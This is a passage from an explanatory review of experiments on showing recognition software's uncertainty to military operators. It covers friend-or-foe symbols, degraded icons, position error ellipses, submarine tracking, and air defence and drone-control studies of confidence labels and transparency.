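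Soldiers had some reason to follow the gauge when they couldn't see well, but it was also least accurate for distant figures. They took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so they often judged a distant figure while the estimate was still rough. A soldier who glanced quickly at the moving gauge might also have seen an unusually high or low value. The paper doesn't report the gauge's accuracy at each distance, so readers can't tell how closely soldiers should have followed it. The paper also doesn't mention any rule for how many filled dots justified an "enemy" call, although researchers survey soldiers about what level of confidence they would require.

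Time pressure may matter more than any of these displays. In the group's earlier experiment, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average and were wrong about only 6.6% of figures in pure camouflage, compared with 27% in the hurried version. The experiments differed in other ways, including the starting distance, but no display in either changed the overall error rate by anywhere near 20 percentage points.

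### Dangers outside the box

A box around one figure can cause attentional tunnelling, drawing attention away from everything else. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* cites Yeh and Wickens (2001), who found that conspicuous cues draw attention away from unexpected targets. It also describes similar problems in medicine, where doctors can stop searching a scan too soon when software marks suspicious areas, especially if the disease is rare. A soldier could likewise stop searching before noticing a gunman the software had missed.

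In the paper's own experiment, forty soldiers did the task with a box, with a soft glow and with no aid. The display made little difference to how often or how quickly they noticed a civilian in a window. The box slightly delayed their decisions about the approaching figure, which they let come to within 25 metres, compared with about 28 metres without an aid. They rated the soft glow as less pleasant to use, although it was meant to be less distracting.

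This was a mild test of tunnelling because the soldiers knew that a civilian might appear, and the civilian moved slightly to attract attention. Yeh and Wickens's work points to the danger of missing a target that nobody expects.

A graded mark might reduce tunnelling, because a faint or uncertain mark gives the viewer a reason to keep searching. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe as evidence that showing the software's uncertainty has this effect. Their later experiment could have tested this effect with soldiers, since it included the gauges and a civilian who no longer moved to attract attention. But they published only the friend-or-foe errors, so it is unclear whether the gauges helped soldiers notice the civilian or gave them one more thing to watch.

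## Experiments on map symbols for uncertain identity and position

The soldiers in those experiments judged one figure at a time. Operators in a ship's operations room or an army headquarters follow dozens of tracks on a map, and each symbol has to show both what an object probably is and where it probably is, which are separate uncertainties. A crew may know a ship's position to within ten metres but not know whose it is, or know that a submarine is hostile but be unable to locate it to within ten kilometres.

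### Identity in the frame

In the US standard MIL-STD-2525 and its NATO counterpart, APP-6, most symbols consist of a frame with an icon inside. The frame's shape and colour show the object's identity and whether it is in space, in the air, on the surface or under water (Fletcher, Arnold and Cockshell, 2011, *Detection of Common Warfighting Symbology (MIL-STD-2525) Air Symbols*). The icon shows the object's type, such as helicopter or missile. Lines and text around the frame can add course, speed, altitude and call sign.

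| Identity | Meaning | Frame for a land unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has tried to identify it yet | Yellow four-leaf shape, with an extra mark |
| Unknown | Someone tried to identify it and could not | Yellow four-leaf shape |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, from its behaviour or origin | Light blue rectangle, with an extra mark |
| Friend | Identified as friendly | Light blue rectangle |
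| Neutral | Supports neither side | Green square |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, from its behaviour or origin | Red diamond, with an extra mark |
| Hostile | Identified as an enemy | Red diamond |

Version B of the US standard marked uncertain identities with a small question mark near the frame's upper right corner. Version C, issued in 2008, replaced the question mark with a broken frame that alternates white with the identity's colour.

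In *Visualization of Uncertainty* (2005), a US Air Force Research Laboratory briefing, Aleva and Schaffner point out that a dotted outline around a symbol already meant that the object was expected or planned to be there. They considered this and the yellow "unknown" frame the only ways the symbols of the time showed uncertainty, although the symbols could carry up to ten kinds of information. An operator who learned this older convention could mistake a "suspect" aircraft drawn with a broken outline for one that hasn't arrived.

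### What "suspect" hides

The seven identities are words, so a force that wants software to assign them must set probability thresholds between them. Suppose it labels a track "suspect" when the probability that it is hostile is at least 60%, and "hostile" when that probability is at least 90%. An aircraft at 62% and another at 89% then get the same symbol, although the odds that the second is hostile are about five times as high.

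Now suppose both aircraft turn slightly towards the ship, and hostile aircraft make such turns 1.25 times as often as others. This weak evidence raises the probability that the first aircraft is hostile from 62% to 67%, and its symbol doesn't change. It raises the probability for the second from 89% to 91%, and its symbol changes to hostile. If the second aircraft turns back, its symbol may change again. A designer can stop the flickering by requiring the probability to fall below, say, 80% before "hostile" reverts to "suspect", but then two aircraft at 85% can have different symbols because of their histories.

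The label "unknown" can cover tracks with quite different probabilities. A track that the software rates 48% hostile, 48% neutral and 4% friendly is almost certainly not friendly, while one rated 34%, 33% and 33% could be any of the three. Both are "unknown", but an operator would have good reason to watch the first more closely.

The suspect category works like the amber level of a graded alert, as long as operators can see it. In version B, suspect and hostile symbols have the same red frame and differ only by a question mark. If another symbol covers the question mark, a suspect aircraft looks the same as a hostile one.

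Fletcher and colleagues tested how well people find these symbols. Twenty-three employees of Australia's defence science organisation looked at displays of 10 or 40 air symbols and pressed a key to say whether a particular identity was present. Each person did 800 trials, half of them with symbols overlapping in pairs by about 50%. The researchers measured how much time each extra symbol added to the search. At 40 milliseconds per symbol, for example, a search would take 1.2 seconds longer with 40 symbols than with 10.

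Overlap made searches much less efficient and caused more errors. Icons inside the frames slowed searches a little without adding errors. With version B, each added symbol slowed searches for friend, suspect and hostile aircraft more than searches for neutral and unknown ones.

Version C's broken frame made suspect and hostile symbols easier to find but assumed friend and friend symbols harder to find, probably because white stands out less from light blue than from red. The participants weren't trained operators and only had to find symbols, not make decisions about them. Still, a crew that can't find a category of symbol quickly is unlikely to benefit from the information it conveys.

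### Degraded icons

Designers could show more of the probability information by varying the symbol continuously. Finger and Bisantz tried this in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), using icons for radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. They degraded or blended the icons so that a contact of doubtful identity had a less distinct icon. In their first study, participants could sort, order and rank icons from five such sets by level of uncertainty.

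Their second study used three of the sets on a simulated radar screen, where participants had to identify each contact as hostile or friendly. The screen showed degraded icons alone, degraded icons with a numerical probability, or ordinary icons with a numerical probability. Participants who had only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and as well on the rest.

A numerical probability is more exact than an icon. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for Australia's defence department, reports that the icons came in a series of 13. If the steps were even, neighbouring icons would differ by about 8 percentage points. That was usually precise enough for participants, who had to choose between "hostile" and "friendly". It would be too coarse for someone ordered to attack only when the probability that a target is hostile reaches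 95%, because the nearest icons would stand for 92% and 100%.

Ranking icons is also easier than reading one, because a person can see which of several icons is the most blurred but has nothing to compare a single icon with. In *Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits*, Kolbeinsson (2013) had people read the uncertainty of icons while flying a simulator. He compared two sets of degraded icons from earlier research with a new set that changed shape and colour. People read the new set much more accurately and were slightly more confident in their readings. Their readings of the degraded icons were more scattered, and they made more errors with those icons when there was no time pressure or distraction. Kolbeinsson therefore doubts that degradation suits every situation, and he criticises the research that produced the older icons.

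Participants in the radar experiment could do well with a rough reading of the icons, while those in the cockpit experiment had to report what the icon meant. Degraded icons may therefore be good enough for sorting contacts into likely friends and likely enemies, but poor for showing a commander how likely a contact is to be either.

### Transparency and numbers in a missile defence game

In a later experiment, participants had to decide whether to destroy objects moving towards a city before they arrived. The objects were missiles or harmless birds and planes. Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, compared three ways of drawing an object whose identity was uncertain. The first was a solid icon of the most likely class. The second was the same icon, with transparency showing how uncertain the class was. In the third,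 transparency showed the probability that the object was a missile. In a fourth group of conditions, participants could switch between the three. Each version appeared with and without a numerical probability beside the icon.

The choice of what to fade makes a large difference, as four imaginary objects show.

| Object | Solid icon | Icon fades with uncertainty | Icon fades as a missile becomes less likely |
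|---|---|---|---|
| 90% missile, 10% plane | Missile | Nearly solid missile | Nearly solid |
| 55% missile, 45% plane | Missile | Pale missile | About half faded |
| 45% missile, 55% plane | Plane | Pale plane | About half faded |
| 10% missile, 90% plane | Plane | Nearly solid plane | Almost invisible |

The first two methods have the same problem as the "suspect" category, because a small change in evidence switches the symbol from a missile to a plane. The third method avoids this, but it makes a 10% chance of a missile hard to see, and a commander protecting a city may not want to overlook that chance.

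Participants did best when they could switch between displays, and the numbers had little effect. When they could see probabilities in either form, they destroyed objects farther from the city and at a lower probability of being missiles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. Acting early leaves time for a second shot if the first misses, but acting at a lower probability destroys more harmless objects. In the game those were simulated birds and planes, but a real crew could be firing at an airliner.

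The result does show that participants didn't ignore the probabilities. They changed when they acted and how much evidence they demanded.

### Which marks people read as uncertainty

An untrained viewer might take a faded symbol to mean that a contact is old, distant, stealthy or unimportant. MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, asked 72 students and professionals who worked with maps to rate from 1 to 7 how logical various marks were as signs of uncertainty. The marks appeared in sets of three symbols, running from certain to uncertain.

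| Average rating | What changed as the symbol became less certain |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | It became fuzzier, lighter, or moved away from the centre of its circle |
| 4 to 5 | It became smaller, more obscured by transparency, or less neatly arranged |
| Below 4 | Its saturation, hue, orientation or shape changed |

Direction mattered. People accepted a lighter symbol as less certain, for instance, but not a darker one.

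The low rating for saturation (the vividness of a colour) surprised the researchers because earlier writers had recommended it. Chung and Wark list several other studies in which saturation also worked poorly. Users in one of those studies still preferred it, so operators' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display.

Military symbols already use hue and shape to show identity, and moving a symbol off centre could suggest that the object has moved. That leaves fuzziness, lightness, size and transparency for showing uncertainty, although a paler red might look like a different identity. MacEachren and colleagues tested symbols that showed only uncertainty, and they list how to combine data and uncertainty in one symbol as an open question.

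The participants also knew what the symbols were for, because the screen labelled one end of each set "certain" and the other "uncertain". They were judging whether the labels fitted, so the experiment can't show that someone who sees a fuzzy symbol without a label would think of uncertainty at all.

In a second experiment, thirty people compared two map regions, each with nine symbols, and chose the less certain one. They took 3.1 seconds on average with simple symbols, such as dots of graded size, and 3.8 seconds with pictures, such as a target or an hourglass. They were not consistently more accurate with either kind. Fuzziness and lightness gave similar speed and accuracy.

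People who worked with maps rated changes of shape a poor sign of uncertainty, yet pilots in Kolbeinsson's cockpit simulator read a symbol set based on changes of shape and colour more accurately than degraded icons. Intuitive marks probably help untrained users, but a trained crew may do better with marks that need explaining but are easy to read exactly.

### From a covariance matrix to an ellipse

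Tracking software calculates where an object probably is from measurements that all contain errors. It stores the estimate as two numbers, such as kilometres east and kilometres north of a reference point. It stores the likely error in a covariance matrix,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_x^2 & \sigma_{xy} \\ \sigma_{xy} & \sigma_y^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the squares of the typical east-west and north-south errors. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ shows whether the two errors are correlated. If an object that is farther east than estimated is probably also farther north, the covariance is positive and the ellipse tilts towards the north-east.

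To draw the ellipse, the software finds the direction in which the position is least certain and the direction at right angles to it. The variances in these two directions, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are the matrix's eigenvalues. The ellipse extends from its centre by

$$k\sqrt{\lambda_1} \quad \text{and} \quad k\sqrt{\lambda_2},$$

where $k$ sets how much probability the ellipse contains. If the errors follow a bell curve in both directions, the probability $p$ that the object is inside is

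$$p = 1 - e^{-k^2/2}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \sqrt{-2\ln(1-p)}.$$

A 50% ellipse has a $k$ of 1.18, and a 95% ellipse has a $k$ of 2.45. An ellipse drawn at one standard deviation contains only 39% of the probability, although many people would expect 68%, the figure for errors in one dimension.

A ship's position might have variances of 2.5 square kilometres both east and north, and a covariance of 1.5. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are then 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Their square roots give typical errors of 2 km along the line from south-west to north-east and 1 km across it. The 50% ellipse extends 2.4 km and 1.2 km from the centre in those directions, and the 95% ellipse extends 4.9 km and 2.4 km. Both ellipses come from the same position estimate, but the 95% ellipse covers more than four times the area.

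Between measurements, the software moves the estimate forward using the ship's estimated course and speed, which also contain errors. An error of 2 metres per second becomes 1.2 km after ten minutes. If the velocity errors are independent of the position errors and have covariance matrix $V$, then after time $t$

$$P_t = P_0 + t^2 V.$$

A typical velocity error of 2 metres per second in every direction adds 1.44 to each eigenvalue after ten minutes and 5.76 after twenty.

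| Time since last measurement | 50% ellipse: reach in each direction | Area | 95% ellipse: reach in each direction | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2.4 and 1.2 km | 9 km² | 4.9 and 2.4 km | 38 km² |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 and 1.8 km | 16 km² | 5.7 and 3.8 km | 69 km² |
| 20 minutes | 3.7 and 3.1 km | 35 km² | 7.6 and 6.4 km | 153 km² |

The 50% ellipse after twenty minutes covers almost the same area as the 95% ellipse at the start. An operator seeing an ellipse of that size can't tell which of the two it is unless the display shows the probability level and the time of the last measurement. A new measurement makes the ellipse shrink again.

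The calculation assumes that the ship keeps a steady course. Real trackers usually add some uncertainty to allow for turns. If they add too little, the ellipse is too small, just as a confidence score can be too high. Engineers can check this by counting how often the true position lies inside the 95% ellipse. The ellipse is likely to miss the ship if the captain turns sharply to avoid detection.

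### The area of uncertainty in APP-6E

Version E of the NATO standard introduced the area-of-uncertainty indicator, a symbol that marks the area where an object is most likely to be, based on its last reported position and the accuracy of the sensor that detected it. According to the documentation for Luciad's mapping software, a developer can draw the area as a circle by specifying a single radius in metres, or as a tilted ellipse by specifying two radii and an angle measured clockwise from true north.

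None of these settings gives the probability that the object is inside, so two allied ships could draw the same circle for very different levels of uncertainty. The circle in Luciad's example has a radius of 5 km. If there is a 95% chance that the object is inside it, there is an even chance that the object is within 2.4 km of the centre. If the circle marks only a 50% chance, the crew would have to search out to 10.4 km to be 95% sure of including the object.

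An uncertainty area based on the last report and the sensor's accuracy does not grow as the report gets older unless someone programs the display to enlarge it. Otherwise, a circle drawn twenty minutes ago will look as precise as a new one, even though the ship may be well outside it.

### Locating a submarine

Submarine crews have long used such displays because passive sonar gives them only the bearing of a sound and the time it arrived. From these, the crew has to work out the other vessel's distance, course and speed. Many combinations can fit the same sequence of bearings, such as a distant fast vessel and a nearby slow one, so the crew manoeuvres its own boat to see which combinations still fit.

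*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1994 experiment by Kirschenbaum and Arruda in which people located a submarine significantly more accurately with an uncertainty ellipse than with a verbal indicator. The paper's own experiment compared spatial displays with a table.

The participants were fifteen US Navy lieutenants who were qualified to command a watch and taught at the Submarine School. The researchers classed seven as experts because they taught tactics or related skills, and eight as non-experts because they taught other subjects, such as navigation. Each officer completed two simulated encounters with a single vessel and announced when its position was certain enough to fire a torpedo. In one encounter, a table listed alternative solutions. In the other, the map and several plots showed the range of possible solutions. Both displays also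 gave a single best estimate.

The decision didn't require an exact position, since a torpedo has its own sonar. Suppose the weapon can find a target anywhere within 5 km of its aim point. In the example above, the chance that the ship is within that distance is over 98% at the last measurement and about 78% twenty minutes later. An officer who mistook the 50% ellipse for a 95% one would see it fit easily inside the 5 km circle at both times. Waiting for a better solution is also risky, because the other vessel may turn, leave the area or detect the submarine.

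| | Share of shots that would have hit |
|---|---|
| Spatial display, all officers | 80% |
| Table, all officers | 62% |
| Experts, both displays | 84% |
| Non-experts, both displays | 54% |
| Non-experts, spatial display | 75% |

Experts performed equally well with either display, and non-experts performed almost as well as them with the spatial one. Officers took an average of 582 seconds with the spatial display and 695 with the table, but the difference wasn't significant. They also talked aloud as they worked, and 31% of their remarks with the table contained conclusions they couldn't have read directly from the screen, compared with 27% with the spatial display. Kirschenbaum and colleagues interpret this as extra mental effort, since an officer using the table has to picture the positions from numbers.

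The paper's figures are seriously inconsistent. Fifteen officers with two encounters each make 30 runs, but the paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37. The reported test statistic of 6.5 also doesn't fit the reported percentages. An ordinary chi-square test of 80% against 62% gives about 1.2 with 30 runs and 1.5 with 37, and even a test that paired each officer's two runs could reach only about 3. Significance requires 3.84. These numbers therefore don't establish a benefit to non-experts, though there may be one.

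The displays also differed in more than format. The researchers acknowledge that the spatial display contained somewhat more information, because one plot graded every possible solution while the table listed only the most likely ones. The experiment didn't include a display without uncertainty, which submariners would have found impossible to work with. It therefore can't show whether displaying uncertainty helps, only whether one way of displaying it may work better than another.

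Their explanation is still plausible. They argue that a display of uncertainty should match the form of the problem, with a drawing for questions about place and something that shows time for questions about timing. An earlier experiment they describe is consistent with this. An animation of the uncertainty helped people judge a ship's arrival time under the most difficult conditions, but spatial and numerical displays didn't.

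Chung and Wark describe a land warfare experiment by St. John and colleagues in which Marines saw a shaded area for an enemy unit's expected location in six hours, arrows for its expected movement, or neither. The shaded area and the arrows each helped them remember the direction and distance of the unit's future position. In a second experiment, uncertainty about the enemy's strength and position made inexperienced participants more likely to wait but didn't affect how long experienced ones took to decide. Making uncertainty more visible could therefore help novices understand the situation but also make them hesitate.

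### Recognition probabilities on a tactical map

Most of these experiments simulated the source of the uncertainty without reference to modern recognition software. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes a trial that displayed such software's probabilities on the kind of map that troops carry. OneSAF, a US Army combat simulation, generated the scenario, and the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map application, displayed it. The symbols represented targets that an AiTR system had identified. The scenario paused at decision points so that the researchers could test what users knew about the situation.

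In one design, a permanent label beside each target showed the probabilities of its possible identities. In the other, each target appeared as a dot, and users had to hold the pointer over it to see the probabilities. Users had higher situational awareness with the labels, which also ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities.

Hovering over 40 dots at two seconds each would take 80 seconds, so a busy user checks only a few, and these tend to be the targets that already look doubtful. A vehicle that the software labels "tank" with 55% confidence looks like any other tank until someone hovers over it, so users have no reason to check it. Air defence crews, who use uncertainty displays under time pressure, would have even less time to check.

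The researchers warn that their sample was small and that they tried only two designs. Situational awareness also measures what users know when the scenario stops, which doesn't show that they would choose better targets. In the experiments on confidence scores, seeing a probability didn't improve some participants' decisions.

### Clutter against neglect

Chung and Wark report in the Australian review that adding text about confidence to a graphical sign of uncertainty led to poorer target identification than the sign alone. They suggest information overload as a possible reason.

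That finding appears to repeat the result of Finger and Bisantz's radar experiment rather than add separate evidence. The original summary is milder, reporting an advantage on only some measures. Together, the radar experiment and the missile defence game suggest that a number adds little when the icon already shows the probability, and sometimes hinders the user.

The tactical map trial doesn't contradict this, because it had no graded icons and its labels replaced information that users had to look for. Together, the three studies suggest keeping one sign of certainty permanently visible. It is unclear whether that sign should be a number or a graded icon, because icons did better in the radar experiment but weren't tested in the map trial.

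Switching between displays worked well in the missile game, while hovering worked poorly on the map. One difference is that a switch changes every object at once, so a user can compare them all, whereas hovering reveals one object at a time. Operators could leave the map uncluttered most of the time and press a key to see every probability, but those who are sure of the picture may never press it.

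In a pilot study of MIL-STD-2525 symbols, Aleva and Schaffner found that people began to lose information when a symbol carried more than four or five kinds at once. Adding certainty to a symbol that already shows identity, domain, type and course may therefore overload it. Chung and Wark also describe an experiment by Omodei and colleagues in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better. If consulted about a design, such people would probably ask for more detail.

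Showing uncertainty on a map doesn't always clutter it. In a study the review also covers, Leitner and Buttenfield had people choose sites for a conservation area and an airport. Showing uncertainty through texture or lightness improved the easier choice and left the harder one unchanged, without slowing either. But those users were planning land use on a still map, with far more time than a crew has with moving tracks.

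Ellipses take up much more room than labels. On a map of a strait 30 km by 30 km, the 95% ellipses from the example, drawn for twenty ships, would have a combined area of 752 square kilometres, more than four-fifths of the map. After twenty minutes without new measurements, their combined area would be over three times that of the map. The combined area of the 50% ellipses would initially be less than a fifth of the map, but on average half the ships would be outside them. Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested only one vessel at a time and note that overlapping areas could be a problem in crowded coastal waters.

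Summers, Jones and Flo (2005), in *Increasing Situational Awareness by Visualizing Uncertainty*, propose map layers that operators can turn on and off, a confidence value on any symbol, and a filter that shows only reports from sources above a chosen reliability, such as 70%. They also propose marking areas that no sensor has covered, so that operators don't mistake a lack of information for a lack of enemies. They present these as design ideas and report no experiment with users. The filter would reduce clutter, but it would also hide reports that fall just short of the cut-off, as a detector's threshold does.

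## Simulator studies of pilots, air defence crews and drone controllers

An air defence operator usually judges a symbol alongside other evidence, such as the aircraft's speed, height and route or a reply by radio, and may have only a few minutes to identify the aircraft. Simulator studies are designed to reproduce these conditions by giving trained people several sources of evidence and a time limit.

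Some simulator studies add an opponent. In *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (Bunting, Selcon and colleagues, 1997), military pilots fought one another in simulated combat beyond visual range, using three versions of a display that combined data from several sensors. A pilot who spends too long reading the display may lose the fight, a more realistic penalty than losing points. Other studies simulate the task but use participants with no relevant training.

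### What the other 7% is

In 1998, Banbury, Selcon, Endsley and colleagues had pilots decide whether to shoot at a target. The display showed the target's identity with a confidence level, and in some conditions also showed the second most likely identity. Without that second identity, a pilot who sees "hostile, 93%" doesn't know what the target might be if it isn't hostile.

Suppose that letting a hostile aircraft go costs 1 unit, wasting a missile on a decoy costs half a unit and shooting down a friend costs 20. If $p_H$ is the probability that the target is hostile, $C_M$ the cost of letting a hostile go, and $p_i$ and $C_i$ the probability and cost of each possible mistake, the pilot should shoot when

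$$\sum_i p_i C_i < p_H C_M.$$

| Most likely identity | The other 7% | Expected cost of shooting | Expected cost of holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, 93% | Decoy | 0.035 | 0.93 |
| Hostile, 93% | Friend | 1.40 | 0.93 |

The pilot should shoot in the first case and hold fire in the second, although the display shows the same confidence in both. A pilot who sees only "hostile, 93%" and assumes the other 7% is split evenly between decoy and friend would put the expected loss from shooting at about 0.72, and so would shoot every time.

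A pilot who holds fire after seeing "friend, 7%" may therefore be reacting sensibly to information that the 93% alone did not give. But a pilot who held fire whenever "friend" came second would be too cautious, because with these penalties shooting is the better choice once the chance of a friend falls below about 5%.

Software that combines sensors can produce such lists even when each sensor gives a clear answer, for example if the radar suggests a hostile aircraft and a radio reply suggests a friend. Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011), in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments*, give the example of a target rated 40% hostile and 60% friendly, and note that this uncertainty may not have been in the original data.

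A second possible identity also takes time to read. Selcon had people make driving and navigation decisions with and without probability labels on the options. People decided faster and felt more confident when the labels clearly favoured one option, but the labels slowed them down when the probabilities were nearly equal. If pilots react the same way, a display of "hostile, 52%; friend, 48%" would delay them. That delay would be dangerous unless they could use it to get a better look, in which case it would be useful.

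### Uncertain sensor data in air defence

The most relevant air defence experiment is reported in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues, 2014). Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators identified objects and ranked them by priority, in a scenario where operators have a few minutes to decide. Only one of the two groups saw how uncertain the data were. Line thickness showed the accuracy of each sensor value, a semi-transparent circle showed the uncertain position, and a number between 0 and 1 showed the quality of the track.

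| Measure | Result for the group that saw the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Attempts before a final identification | Significantly fewer |
| Identities chosen | More "hostile" and "suspect" |
| Priorities chosen | Higher |
| Correct detections, misses and false alarms | No significant difference |
| Time to classify an object | No increase |
| Reported workload | No increase |
| Reported confidence | No significant difference |

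The display changed the operators' decisions. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that when safety is at stake, experts who see uncertainty assume the worst.

Assuming the worst is only partly rational. Suppose one aircraft in ten is hostile, and an accurate speed reading multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by nine. The probability rises from 10% to 50%. If the display shows that the reading is rough, the same reading might multiply the odds by only three, which gives 25%. If the reading instead points to a harmless aircraft, the probability falls to about 1% when the reading is accurate, but only to about 4% when it is rough. Signs of uncertainty should therefore make operators more suspicious of aircraft that looked harmless and less suspicious of aircraft that looked hostile. An operator who becomes more suspicious of both is misusing the information, unless they are simply requiring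 less evidence before calling an aircraft hostile. Requiring less evidence is sensible if "suspect" only means that the crew will watch the aircraft more closely.

If operators label more aircraft hostile or suspect without getting better at telling them apart, false alarms should eventually rise. The experiment found no significant rise, but it was too small to rule one out. If the groups were equal, each had 11 operators. If operators' error rates typically varied by 15 percentage points and the display changed the average rate by 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect the change only about three times in ten.

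The display also showed uncertainty in the sensor data rather than a machine's confidence in an identity. An operator who sees a thick line beside a speed value still has to work out what the line means for the aircraft's identity. A classifier's score would remove that step but would not show which measurement was uncertain.

In a later comparison, expert and novice air traffic operators did not differ significantly in how well or how fast they identified threatening targets, although the experts took longer on average. The experts were significantly more confident. They also opened the detailed information about each object more often, which may explain the extra time. None of the novices said the signs of uncertainty made them more confident.

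The novices' lower confidence may have been justified, because they knew less about how military and civil aircraft behave. The experts' greater confidence is harder to justify, since they didn't perform significantly better, though the comparison may have missed a real advantage. The comparison also can't show whether the uncertainty display helped either group, as that would require testing both groups without it. The submarine experiment by Kirschenbaum and colleagues did compare two displays, and the format seemed to matter more to non-experts.

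### Separating uncertainty from explanation

Riveiro's colleague Tove Helldin studied displays that show the software's reasoning as well as its uncertainty, an approach researchers call transparency. In *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) interviewed operators who do threat evaluation, judging whether a target has the intent, capability and opportunity to attack. The interviews covered the need for displays of uncertainty and of the system's reasons, and how to improve them.

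A confidence percentage and an explanation help an operator in different ways. "Threat, 70%" helps the operator decide how much evidence to look for. "Threat, because it is descending towards the ship and doesn't answer the radio" shows what to check, and an operator who knows that the aircraft's radio is broken can discount its silence. With only the percentage, the operator wouldn't know that the software had relied on that silence.

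The group also tested a classification aid with fighter pilots. In the first condition, the pilots had only text about the object. The second added the software's suggested class, and the third added graphs of the sensor values, including uncertain past values. The pilots classified objects correctly most often and gave the highest trust ratings in the third condition. They took longer in both conditions with the aid than with text alone, and reported a slightly higher workload in the third.

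Since the third condition added evidence and uncertainty together, the pilots may have done better only because they had more data. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, concludes that transparency can improve performance and trust calibration but may also increase workload and slow decisions. The air defence operators showed neither drawback, perhaps because both of their displays contained the same sensor values and only one also indicated how accurate those values were.

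In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of software that recommended two plans for each mission. The software's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the software's reasoning, or the plan with the reasoning, projected outcomes and the uncertainty of those outcomes. Participants performed better and trusted the software more as the display gave more information, and neither workload nor response time rose. Because the fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, their separate effects can't be determined.

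In 2020, Stowers and colleagues reported a follow-up that made uncertainty a separate step, after reasoning and projections. They had earlier written of this research that transparency helped performance, but that showing uncertainty might lower trust and make the software seem less usable. Lower trust could help if people were accepting too many wrong plans.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on ships that avoid collisions automatically, found a similar pattern with trained users. Layers of information about the system's reasoning affected the situation awareness and task performance of 34 navigators but not their mental workload. This is evidence about explanation, not confidence scores.

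*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) tested explanations and confidence labels separately. Participants chose an unmanned vehicle for each mission and could accept or reject the software's advice. The researchers varied how much the display explained the advice and, independently, whether it described the software as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. More explanation made participants faster and more accurate. Confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

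The participants did use the labels. When the software was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and they took longer. The effects on accuracy can cancel out. Suppose the software gives 50 pieces of low-confidence advice, of which 35 are right. An operator who accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice makes 40.5 correct decisions on average. If the label makes the operator more cautious and both rates become 80%, the average is 40.

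The label changed how readily people accepted advice, whereas an explanation could help them find the specific error. "Somewhat confident" gives a drone controller a reason to doubt a plan, but "this plan assumes the road is open" gives the controller a specific assumption to check. An explanation is less useful when the controller cannot check it, as is often the case when a neural network classifies a distant vehicle.

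### Using uncertainty to direct attention

A system can also use its uncertainty to choose which cases the operator sees. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested this in a small experiment for the US Army. Untrained participants identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile from five cues, each only partly informative. The computer used four of the cues, and participants had to learn the fifth for themselves.

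The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, participants made every decision. In the second, the computer made every decision. In the third, the computer decided and participants could overrule it. In the fourth, called screening, the computer directed participants to the aircraft whose cues conflicted most.

When few aircraft were approaching, every arrangement that included a person did better than the computer alone. When many were approaching, only screening kept the full benefit of including a person. Participants who could overrule any decision probably did not have time to find the computer's mistakes.

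In a hypothetical example, a computer has to identify 40 aircraft. It is right 95% of the time on the 32 clear cases and 60% of the time on the 8 ambiguous ones, so working alone it identifies 35.2 correctly on average. An operator has time to judge eight aircraft and is right 85% of the time on either kind. If the operator takes over the eight ambiguous ones, the average rises to 37.2. If the operator picks eight at random, it falls to just under 35, because most of them are clear cases, on which the computer is more accurate.

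Screening doesn't require the operator to interpret a percentage, which avoids many of the problems found in experiments on confidence scores. But it depends on the computer correctly identifying ambiguous cases. The Air Force's experimental program, which had 90% confidence but 25% accuracy, would have sent few of its errors to a person. Chinnis and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and their participants had no air defence experience.

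### When waiting is the right decision

Commanders who see uncertainty can also wait for more information. In the land warfare experiment by St. John and colleagues (2000), only the inexperienced participants became more likely to wait.

Whether waiting is a mistake depends on what can happen in the meantime. Suppose a crew would attack a track now, but waiting 30 seconds would settle its identity. Let $p$ be the probability that it is hostile and $r$ the chance that a hostile aircraft releases its weapon during the wait. If $C_W$ is the cost of a wrongful attack and $C_M$ the cost of failing to stop a hostile, waiting is better when

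$$r < \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_W}{C_M}.$$

If both errors are equally bad and the display shows 70%, the crew should wait unless the chance of a weapon release is above 43%. At 95%, that threshold falls to about 5%. If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 59% even when the display shows 97%.

A display of identity uncertainty shows $p$ but not $r$. Experienced commanders may be less affected by it because they may already have a sense of how quickly a situation will become dangerous. A novice may respond only to the uncertainty on the screen and wait too long. Showing the time left before an aircraft comes within range would address that problem more directly than removing the uncertainty from the display.

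### A time limit isn't always time pressure

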